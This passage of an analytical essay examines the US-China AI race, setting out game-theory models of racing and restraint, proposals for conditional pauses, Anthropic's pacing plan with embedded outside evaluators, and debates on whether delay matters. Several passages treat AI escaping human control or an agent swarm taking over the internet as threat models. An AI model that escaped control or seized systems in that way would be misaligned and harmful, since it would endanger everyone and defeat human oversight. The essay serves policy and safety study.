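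AI will make armies stronger even if it never lets anyone dominate the world, and no government wants the weaker army. Defenders of the race can make this more modest claim instead, and Bauschard agrees that the United States needs drones and defences that can counter China's. But the same argument applies to aircraft and missiles, and governments still delay new aircraft when tests go badly, even though their rivals are building aircraft too. To justify cutting short the tests on AI that might escape human control, a government needs the stronger claim that a few months could decide everything.

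### Security, and the case against regulation

Companies such as Anthropic say that they would build AI more carefully than whoever replaced them. The national argument does not require this, since it would hold even if Chinese developers were more careful than American ones, as long as their government would put the resulting AI to worse use. A person can therefore accept the argument and still have no reason to think that American AI will be safe.

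A government also has powers that a company lacks. It can slow all of its own companies at once, so that none loses customers to the others. It can try to slow the rival, for example by restricting chip sales, and it can negotiate directly with the other government that matters most. Anthropic cannot do any of these things, so it has a stronger case than a government does for saying that the race will continue whatever it does.

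Yet people often use the national argument to oppose rules that only a government could make. In 2021 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, claimed that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation". Altman warned the Senate in May 2023 that regulating AI could slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reports that Vance warned in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. Trump revoked the previous administration's directive on AI oversight soon after taking office in January 2025. Garekar reports that an order Trump signed in June 2026 let companies decide whether the government would review their new models.

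The argument is strongest against a rule that would delay frontier models by more than the American lead. It has little force against a two-week safety test, and almost none against a rule about how schools or employers use existing models. A hundred small rules could add up to a long delay, particularly if every US state wrote its own, but that is a reason to assess their combined effect or pass one national law. Later events have also weakened Schmidt's comparison. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public, and its developers have stayed within months of the Americans.

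## The case that belief in the race creates the race

American officials defend speed partly on the premise that China will not stop, whatever the United States does. Some critics answer that acting on this premise could make it true, even if it was false to begin with. With two rivals, A and B, the process would go like this:

1. A says that B will build advanced AI whatever A does.
2. A therefore speeds up and drops rules that might delay its own developers.
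3. B takes this as proof that A will not stop.
4. B speeds up too.
5. A's first statement now looks correct, so A speeds up again.

This can happen even if nobody lies or wants a race. B can see how fast A is building but not why, and a country that hurries out of fear looks much like one that hurries to dominate. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures look like threats to the other and both end up less secure. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that talk of an AI race can create such a dilemma as well as describe one.

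However, A predicted both that B would build the technology and that B would act the same way whatever A did. The second prediction was wrong, because B hurried because A did. A is unlikely to notice the mistake, since it never finds out how B would have behaved if A had held back.

### Where the story came from

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early on about the rhetoric of an AI race as well as an actual race. The dangers they considered included developers cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

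Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He wrote that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

The journalist Yi-Ling Liu, who has worked with him on the subject, presents some of the evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese government has made no concerted effort to centralize control of computing power, which Liu thinks a serious state project would need. Washington hasn't always acted as if it were in a race to superintelligence either, since it has let Nvidia sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions.

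There is less evidence that American talk has made China speed up. Liu reports that the researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence about a government's decisions, but it suggests how the third step might work, with A's rhetoric weakening the people in B who would have argued for restraint.

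### Racing, and being in a race

Katja Grace distinguishes between people racing and a situation that rewards racing. She wrote in Time in 2023 that in an ordinary arms race, one side can at least get ahead and win. With AI, the winner may be the AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move. Grace found this distinction hard to get across because the developers say they are racing and are plainly going fast.

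In her 2026 post on worldspiritsockpuppet, she answers by describing champions fiercely playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but that is the wrong strategy for anyone who wants a prize. She makes the same point by describing cities dragging in wooden horses, where the other cities' hurry is no evidence that the horses contain treasure.

The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading their rivals to slow down. Both justifications require that going faster benefits whoever does it. Grace writes that if somebody wants to risk your family's lives to win a chess championship, it is important to know whether the championship exists.

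Racing may benefit some people and not others. Most of us have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, as Grace pointed out in Time, but their investors and researchers may care a great deal. A company could therefore be right that it is in a race, and the public could still be better off if nobody raced.

### Three games

Some invented numbers make the distinction clearer. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and each cares only about its own outcome. Winning with the AI under control is worth 100 points, and coming second is worth 0. If the AI escapes control, both countries lose *L* points, whoever built it.

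- If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning, and the AI stays under control.
- If only one races, it is sure to finish first, but there is a 20% chance that its AI escapes control.
- If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The chance of losing control rises to 30%, because each cuts more corners.

A country that races alone can therefore expect 80 − 0.2*L* points, and its rival can expect −0.2*L*. If both race, each can expect 35 − 0.3*L*. The three tables below differ only in how bad losing control would be.

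If *L* is 100, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A −20, B 60 |
| **A races** | A 60, B −20 | A 5, B 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 60 by racing and 50 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and −20 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so they both race and get 5 each instead of 50. The replacement argument holds here, at least as a matter of self-interest. But each country would gain 45 points from an enforceable agreement to hold back, so A still has a strong reason to seek one.

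If *L* is 200, they are in a *stag hunt*, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A −40, B 40 |
| **A races** | A 40, B −40 | A −25, B −25 |

In this game, belief in a race can create one, because A now does best by doing whatever B does. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B will. If a series of alarming speeches lowers A's confidence from 70% to 50%, A should switch to racing, although nothing about the technology or B's intentions has changed. If B's confidence in A falls as well, both will race, and each will think it was right about the other.

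If *L* is 400, the winner also loses:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 50, B 50 | A −80, B 0 |
| **A races** | A 0, B −80 | A −85, B −85 |

Holding back is now best for A whatever B does, so the replacement argument fails even if B is certain to race and refuses to negotiate. If A joins in, a catastrophe becomes more likely, and the chance of winning isn't worth the added risk. In Time, Grace compared this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person considers sprinting, reasoning that Bob might sprint anyway, and less carefully.

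But the margin in this last case is small. If A's joining raised the risk from 20% to only 28%, A would get −76 by racing, which is better than −80. A careful company that expects its joining to add little danger, or to reduce it, can therefore agree with Grace about how bad a catastrophe would be and still decide to race.

### Which game the United States and China are playing

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. This could be true in a stag hunt, and would certainly be true if the race would leave even its winner worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing even if the other held back.

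*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which two countries' economies grow most if they cooperate, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. They play only once, whereas rivals who meet repeatedly can punish each other for cheating, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Real governments do meet repeatedly, unless one of them wins so completely that the contest ends.

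Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt. If so, each country needs good reason to expect restraint from the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that reason without trust. In the stag hunt above, inspections that raised each side's confidence from 50% to 70% would be enough, even if neither side liked the other any better.

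The disagreement is therefore partly about how much governments fear losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a fuller model, in which one country can be ahead and nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. If governments think that losing control would be bad enough compared with losing the race, pausing becomes in their own interest. Roussel and colleagues judge that the room for a stable moratorium is limited now but growing, as researchers and the public become more worried. Talk can also help to prevent a race, if it convinces governments that the danger is real.

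Their model also has a case that the tables leave out, in which the leader prefers to pause but the country behind sees a chance to overtake and races. Each country is most tempted to sprint when the two are nearly level. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer the contest, the more sense a truce makes. The model and the article could both be right, in which case a truce would be most valuable when it was hardest to keep.

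A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares the risk but only the winner gets the prize. This doesn't follow, because extinction would also kill the people of the country that caused it. But if B will race anyway, A already faces a 20% risk and has to consider only the 10 percentage points that its own racing would add. Those 10 points are not enough to stop A from racing in the stag hunt, but they are in the last game.

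### A race without a finish line

Law professors Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the prize is as large as the racers suppose. They argue that the AI race has no clear end like the moon landing in the space race, because each new ability gives its owner an advantage only until others copy it. To win permanently, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians should say so openly if they are leading Americans towards that.

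Because B can copy A, faster progress by A can also speed up B without changing what B believes about A. OpenAI said little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it came out in September 2024. But competitors learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train their own models on the answers.

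Some technological leads do last. The United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades because building them takes factories and skills that are hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns from AI that improves itself, but self-improvement might still extend a lead.

They still think an American lead is worth having, but they object to treating it as so important that the usual weighing of costs and benefits no longer applies. They quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". If the lead is temporary, accepting imperfect alignment is a large risk for a small reward.

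### Competition that the talk did not create

Companies wanted profits and governments wanted strong armies long before anyone spoke of an AI race, and they would still want them if everyone stopped talking about one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a few talented researchers and China announcing ambitious goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) raised the same worries about the rhetoric but concluded that, in practice, an AI race had long been established.

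Chinese companies also have their own motives. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. American talk may have influenced him, but a large technology company would want better AI without encouragement from Washington.

Even if belief did create the race, correcting the belief might not end it. A false rumour that a bank is failing can start a run that makes it fail, and disproving the rumour afterwards does not recover the depositors' money. Likewise, an American president who stopped saying "race" but kept removing rules and building data centres would not reassure Chinese leaders.

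This reply is convincing about words, but it doesn't show that rivals will go just as fast whatever anyone does. Arbel and Tokson expect that without a national policy of racing, developers would still compete as usual but would take more time to test their systems, if only to avoid being sued.

Scott Alexander concedes part of each side's case in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Astral Codex Ten from before GPT-5. He argues that some pioneers of electricity, cars and computers grew rich, but every developed country now has all three, and the balance of power hardly changed. Even America's stealth bombers left its rivals with planes that were only slightly worse. Nuclear weapons were different because countries without them had no slightly worse substitute.

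Alexander thinks AI would be like nuclear weapons only if it suddenly began to improve itself so fast that a six-month lead became a lead of centuries. But then nobody would have time to check that the AI still did what its makers wanted, so alignment would be the most urgent problem. He therefore objects to people who dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology, and then refuse to delay on the grounds that AI is a race, since losing the lead in an ordinary technology would be no disaster.

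He thinks winning can still matter. If not everyone would cooperate, he would want developers who had learned how to align AI to finish first, as in Plan C, which he later defended. His dilemma is less clear-cut if AI speeds up research over months rather than overnight, because the leader could then pull far ahead and still have some time to check its systems.

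## The case for holding back, alone or on condition that others follow

The plan for careful developers to finish first assumes that their care would make a difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than design them, so nobody can choose exactly what such a system will want. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could wipe out humanity, and its makers would have no second attempt. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether the builder is American or Chinese, careful or reckless, because none of them would control the result. They want governments everywhere to ban the work by treaty.

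If they are right, the worse-builder claim is false in the way that matters most, because having careful companies in front would not improve the odds. Nothing would be lost by stopping, and even a tiny increase in the chance of a global pause would justify it. The timing claim could still be true. An engineer might accept the book's whole argument and still believe that her resignation would not delay the disaster by a day, but she would have lost the main reason for staying.

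Few people who work on AI safety are so sure. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate that August in which Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond today's institutions or anything close to them. His opponent, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, disagreed strongly. In November, Irving wrote in favour of a company pausing by itself. His two positions are consistent, because a pause to do alignment research is more useful if the research can succeed.

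### Stopping without being sure

Mowshowitz presumes that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue. He does not know whether alignment is hopeless in a race, though he respects people who think it is. He thinks stopping could still be right for other reasons even if all four assumptions that Alexander attributes to the other side were false.

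They disagree mainly about whether stopping would ruin the fallback plan, in which careful companies use up their lead at the last moment. Mowshowitz accepts that it would if every careful person and company stopped, but nobody makes that decision for all of them. He thinks a few more resignations, or a reasonable campaign for stopping, would probably help both plans, though he is unsure.

Someone can consistently welcome a few public resignations by a company's alignment researchers and dread a mass resignation. If five out of 200 resign in public, the company loses 2.5% of its alignment staff, and the news might lead legislators to demand tests from every developer, including the reckless ones. If all 200 resign, the company still has its models but nobody to make them safe.

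This depends on public warnings changing people's minds, which Mowshowitz considers obvious. One case suggests they can. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown after a week in which Anthropic employees warned that AI's current path could lead to human extinction. But Amodei gives other reasons for changing his mind, and employees can give warnings without resigning.

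*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from October 2025, makes a similar point about money. Far more money goes into making AI safe during a race than into stopping the race by international agreement, so the next donation might do more good on the second project, even if the donor thinks the first is more likely to succeed. A commenter replied that the two projects still conflict directly, because people who have given up on stopping the race will want the careful side to go faster. The projects do conflict over speed, but most alignment research would be useful under either plan.

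### Good intentions as a reason to go faster

Alexander's analogies make withdrawing look like surrender, and Pace replies with three that make joining in look like a crime. In the first, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, and another group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that foils the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. In the second, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, planning to make it safe once everyone has joined. The third is almost a literal description of the AI race. A company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's, and an employee has to decide whether to stay.

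The Mexican example weakens Alexander's argument less than it seems to, because in it the government has already stopped the cartels. Alexander asks what the second group should do while the cartels are still arming and no government is about to step in. Pace's question is a better guide for legislators, who can restrain every company and need not exempt one because of its good intentions. The social network example is closer to Alexander's problem, since nobody has stopped the first network. But whether to join the second depends on whether its founders could make it safe, and people who disagree about alignment will disagree about that too.

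Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C on grounds that don't depend on how hard alignment is. He judges how to treat other people by asking whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way, a test he learned partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. One of those essays contrasts debate, which under good conditions favours whoever is right, with violence, which works equally well for both sides. Buterin thinks "we are the good guys, so we should accelerate" is more like violence, because any company or government that believes in itself can say it, and nearly all of them do. He suspects that most conflicts are between people with equally good grounds for thinking they are right. If so, someone who shows opponents no mercy for the sake of justice looks much like someone who is merely selfish.

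Plan C does especially badly on this test because a lead is relative. If three companies each consider themselves the careful one and all finish two months sooner, the gaps between them stay the same and the world has two months less to prepare.

A rule that would work very well if everyone followed it can be disastrous if only some people do. Stopping regardless of what others do easily passes Buterin's test, but Alexander objects that the reckless companies would not stop. "Stop if the others stop" is safer for whoever adopts it, but if everyone adopts it and nobody goes first, they all keep racing.

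### A pause that can end

Irving wants one company to go first, but not necessarily forever. He proposes a *conditional pause*, meaning a halt by one developer or state that ends if the others do not follow. It has four main parts:

1. A leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable. It might stop only its largest training runs, or also the small experiments that look for ways to improve the next model.
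2. The company decides for itself what counts as pausing, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everybody else. It can fit the pause to the teams and projects it already has, and offer to adapt and tighten the definition so that other companies and countries can join.
3. It moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, it starts training again.

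Alexander objected that a company that stops loses its lead and its alignment team, leaving nothing for Plan C. Irving answers that this applies only to a weak version of the proposal, as Alexander admits. A company that pauses on Irving's terms keeps its researchers and gives up only part of its lead.

In the earlier example, two careful companies, Ash and Birch, reach the brink in January and February, and a careless one, Cedar, reaches it in June. If Ash pauses for two months and nobody follows, it arrives in March. Birch still arrives in February, so the careful companies' joint lead over Cedar shrinks from five months to four. The joint lead would also be four months if Ash shut down for good, but Birch would have to use it alone.

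A short pause therefore does much less harm if others don't follow. With the invented numbers used earlier, stopping for good had to raise the chance of a global pause by more than 30 percentage points to be worthwhile. If a short pause lowers the chance of surviving a continued race only from 50% to 48%, an increase of a little over 4 points is enough.

The gain may also be smaller, since a rival who knows that Ash will soon resume can wait out the pause without joining it. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the rival should do that. But in the stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, Ash's pause could give the rival the evidence it needs to hold back too.

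Irving argues that it is no easier to get a company to promise to pause if its competitors do than to get it to pause first, even though the promise requires nothing of the company until they act. The promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

Suppose Ash promises to pause if Birch does. Birch then announces a halt to its large training runs but continues its small experiments and keeps its orders for new chips. Ash's safety team might say this counts as a pause and its sales team might say it doesn't, and meanwhile Ash carries on. A company that goes first doesn't have this problem at the start, since it knows whether it has stopped. It has the problem later, when it must decide whether anyone has followed. By then it has already paused, so indecision prolongs the pause instead of preventing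 it. But its investors will be losing money and will want it to conclude that nobody has followed.

A government could do the same on a larger scale. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, sets out the view of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose plans Alexander adapted. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. The two countries would then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume development only if negotiations failed and China's government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

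### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. In his September essay he defines *pacing* as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, and letting outsiders confirm that this has happened. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked computer systems in 2026 could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

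1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team from an outside organization, such as the evaluator METR, roughly the access that employees have. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances unchecked. Some such agreements are legally difficult, so they would need governments' support.
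3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them. The United States would talk to China about safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

The first step makes the other two more believable, because people have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if nobody can check it. It also addresses a weakness in companies' own safety reports. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators' access would be permanent. They had started work by November.

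In Part 2, published on November 30, Amodei outlines a law that would require every frontier company to assess the risks of new models, submit them to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to make its future models more capable. Without this wait, a company could use a new model to develop its successor before anyone had time to study the new model. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and would like a longer wait.

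Anthropic has taken two more steps alone. It will try a 14-day waiting period, which Amodei described as a small first step towards a speed limit, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident prompted the delay.

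When StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on LessWrong, one reader asked how anyone could know that the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. An outsider cannot tell, but an embedded evaluator probably could.

Even if the delay is real, it differs from Irving's pause because Anthropic did not stop its other research on more capable models, and because the delay does not depend on what competitors do. Competitors have no particular reason to follow, since training will resume either way. The delay does show that a leading company can hold back a model for safety without being forced to, which many people doubted.

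### What Amodei has dropped, and what he keeps

In January 2026, Amodei already thought AI threatened human existence. But by Puel's account, he also thought slowing it down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue without limits if democracies held back. In June, Anthropic wanted developers to establish a way to pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, but it warned that a slowdown by one company could backfire if less cautious ones kept going, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports. By November, Anthropic was unilaterally delaying a training run.

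Amodei has therefore dropped the timing claim and now thinks companies and governments can change how soon AI reaches dangerous levels. He has also dropped the broad form of the no-agreement claim, since he thinks American companies will be able to accept common limits and that China is worth approaching.

He keeps a narrower form of it. In Part 2 he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He keeps the eventual claim because he thinks too many actors can build powerful AI for all of them to stop. He still applies the worse-builder claim to other companies and to authoritarian states, which he says must not build AI first.

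Amodei's position on China is now mostly a matter of degree. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that the gaps between American companies are rarely more than a few months. A six-week delay would therefore equal an eighth to a quarter of such a lead over China, but it could equal half of Anthropic's lead over its nearest American rival. The delay threatens Anthropic's commercial position much more than the American lead over China.

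One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought this combination of views rational. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. Then Anthropic should ask everyone to slow down, but should not drop out if they refuse. This argument works only if the gap between builders really is that large. Even then, the better option carries a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, which is a strong reason to look for a third option.

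Lifland thinks Amodei is too hopeful about what the United States can achieve without China. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The AI Futures Project thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so it would require an international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate. If so, speeding up the whole field to spread them isn't worth it.

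Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so if he came to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, he would have to stop even if someone else was certain to continue.

### Being able to stop

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, weighs the reasons for and against restraint. He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself. His main argument is that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that humanity could lose everything if developers build the next one before they have had enough, even if AIs do most of the safety research. He argues that someone who accepts that this could happen but rules out slowing down is in effect planning to die in those cases.

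He most firmly defends "building the brakes", meaning that societies should develop the ability to restrain AI development in case they find stronger evidence that they must. This is easier to accept than a pause today. Someone who puts the danger at only 5% can still want brakes, just as a driver who expects a safe trip does.

Carlsmith sees some grounds for hope because frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, which governments can control. Political will could also change dramatically as AI transforms the world. But better methods are much harder to control than chips. If 10,000 chips remain outside an agreement's control and better methods double what each chip can do every year, then after three years those chips can do the work that 80,000 could do at the start. A treaty that was safe when governments signed it could therefore become dangerous even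 if nobody buys more chips.

Restarting after a halt is also difficult. Carlsmith calls a simple halt "red-lighting" and permission to take the next step "green-lighting". To agree that a new system is safe enough to build, countries might have to show one another their methods, which they would be reluctant to do. They might also concentrate the work in fewer groups. But if they cannot keep the halt in place for long, they will soon need a way to decide which systems are safe enough to build.

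He worries most that restraint could give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that an international body able to decide who may build advanced AI would be dangerously powerful. He also worries about a public backlash against badly designed rules, and about progress that builds up during a halt and then arrives all at once.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that people worry far too much about stopping AI more than necessary. She argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also doesn't expect a halt to last forever, because people won't forget about a technology that could do them so much good. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again.

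This is a good answer to the fear of losing AI's benefits permanently, but Carlsmith's two main worries are about who gains power in the meantime. They apply much more to a long international halt than to Irving's pause, which gives nobody authority over anyone else's research and need not last longer than the American lead. Even a long halt has to be compared with the race it would replace. If superintelligence gives its first owner control over everyone else, winning the race would also concentrate power, in a company or government that no treaty restrained.

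## What follows from "eventually" and what follows from "soon regardless"

Every proposal to slow AI down assumes that holding back can change when advanced AI arrives. Many people doubt this because they think a technology arrives once the conditions for it exist. Nick Bostrom has stated this view more carefully than most, and his version gives very little support to racing.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He calls this the *technological completion conjecture*.

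Bostrom names no date and no builder. His conjecture would be true whether a Californian company built superintelligence in 2028 or a university in some future country built it in 2600. It can therefore support the claim that someone will eventually build it, but not that someone will build it soon regardless of what we do. He explicitly allows that how we direct research funding might affect how soon we obtain a capability. His view is even compatible with thinking that the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time if history ran again.

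The condition is about science and technology in general, so it would still hold if governments banned only AI. Suppose governments forbid large AI training runs, but engineers go on improving chips and biologists go on studying the brain. Bostrom expects people to obtain the neglected capability anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct route take only a tiny effort. After decades under the ban, a small group might be able to train on a few cheap machines what now takes a data centre, and the ban would then fail.

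Applied to AI, Bostrom's conjecture is a bold claim, because it implies that no ban could last forever while other research continued. He says it could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to reach, or if people never develop the technology it requires. He also has a milder version, in which humanity obtains *most* of the important capabilities in the long run. Someone who accepts only that version can still hope that superintelligence will be an exception.

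### What each claim would justify

If someone else will build advanced AI eventually, but not soon regardless of what we do, a delay of one year or ten is still possible. Researchers at the AI Futures Project take this position. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it to 2040, so that the world is ready when it comes.

The value of such a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose that building superintelligence in 2030 carries a 20% chance of catastrophe. If ten years of alignment research would halve that chance, waiting until 2040 would reduce it to 10%. If nobody does the research, humanity faces the same 20% risk in 2040, after ten more years of ordinary life but without whatever good AI would have done in that time. Bostrom adds that the results may depend on the order in which people develop technologies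 and the laws in place when those technologies arrive. A delay could therefore help even without progress on alignment, for instance if defences against hacking improved in the meantime.

If the timing claim is true, restraint delays advanced AI very little, but even a very short delay might still matter when the stakes are this high. Suppose that each month of preparation lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A delay of two and a half days would lower it by about 0.008 points, which in a world of eight billion people is equivalent to saving about 650,000 lives.

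The same delay could also do harm. About 170,000 people die every day, so if advanced AI would soon prevent half of those deaths, waiting two and a half days would mean over 200,000 more deaths. The benefit and the harm would both be ten times as large for a delay ten times as long. So we can't tell from a delay's shortness whether it is good or bad, only that its other effects are likely to matter more. A company that stops might lose its place to a more reckless one, or might persuade a rival to stop too, and either could easily outweigh the effects of a delay of two and a half days. The timing claim therefore removes the objection that building AI brings the danger closer, but a developer still needs some other reason to build it.

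### Why the date might hardly move

The oldest evidence comes from the history of science. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one author because other researchers gave up when they learned that someone had beaten them.

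If Merton was right, few individual scientists are indispensable. But independent discoveries can come years apart. Newton worked out his calculus about ten years before Leibniz. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and scientists largely ignored them until 1900, when other botanists reached the same results. These histories are good evidence that someone else would eventually make the same discovery, but mixed evidence that they would make it soon. Most of the discoveries also took little more than a notebook or a workshop, whereas a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, so far fewer people could build one independently.

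The gaps between today's leading models are better evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #195* that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of ability and was only three points behind on another. If Anthropic had disappeared that month, its customers could have switched to an almost equally capable model the same day.

It is harder to infer from this how soon OpenAI would have built the *next* model without Anthropic. AI companies learn from one another's releases and hire one another's staff, so losing Anthropic might have delayed OpenAI by more than the gap between their models. The delay might also have been shorter, since a company that lost its main competitor could gain its customers and researchers and go faster. The gap between two models is therefore only a reasonable first guess at how much one company's withdrawal would delay AI.

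### Six weeks that cost two or three days

One published estimate suggests that a pause by a single developer does little to delay dangerous AI capabilities. After Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, the AI Futures Project estimated the effect using its simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland reports that dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

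The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its other research. If its researchers find a better training method in December, they can use it in a run that starts in January and recover much of the lost time. Developers also improve their models a good deal after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed that companies agree to limit how well their models predict text, the skill that pretraining teaches, until the companies are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He acknowledged that such limits would miss advances made outside pretraining (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

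So the estimate is small largely because the measure was mild. The timing claim is about how quickly others would replace Anthropic if it stopped altogether, which the estimate doesn't measure.

The same group forecasts much longer delays from other measures. If Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models stayed in force while AI took over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has at least five times the effect, because it applies to each new model and slows the work needed to build the next one.

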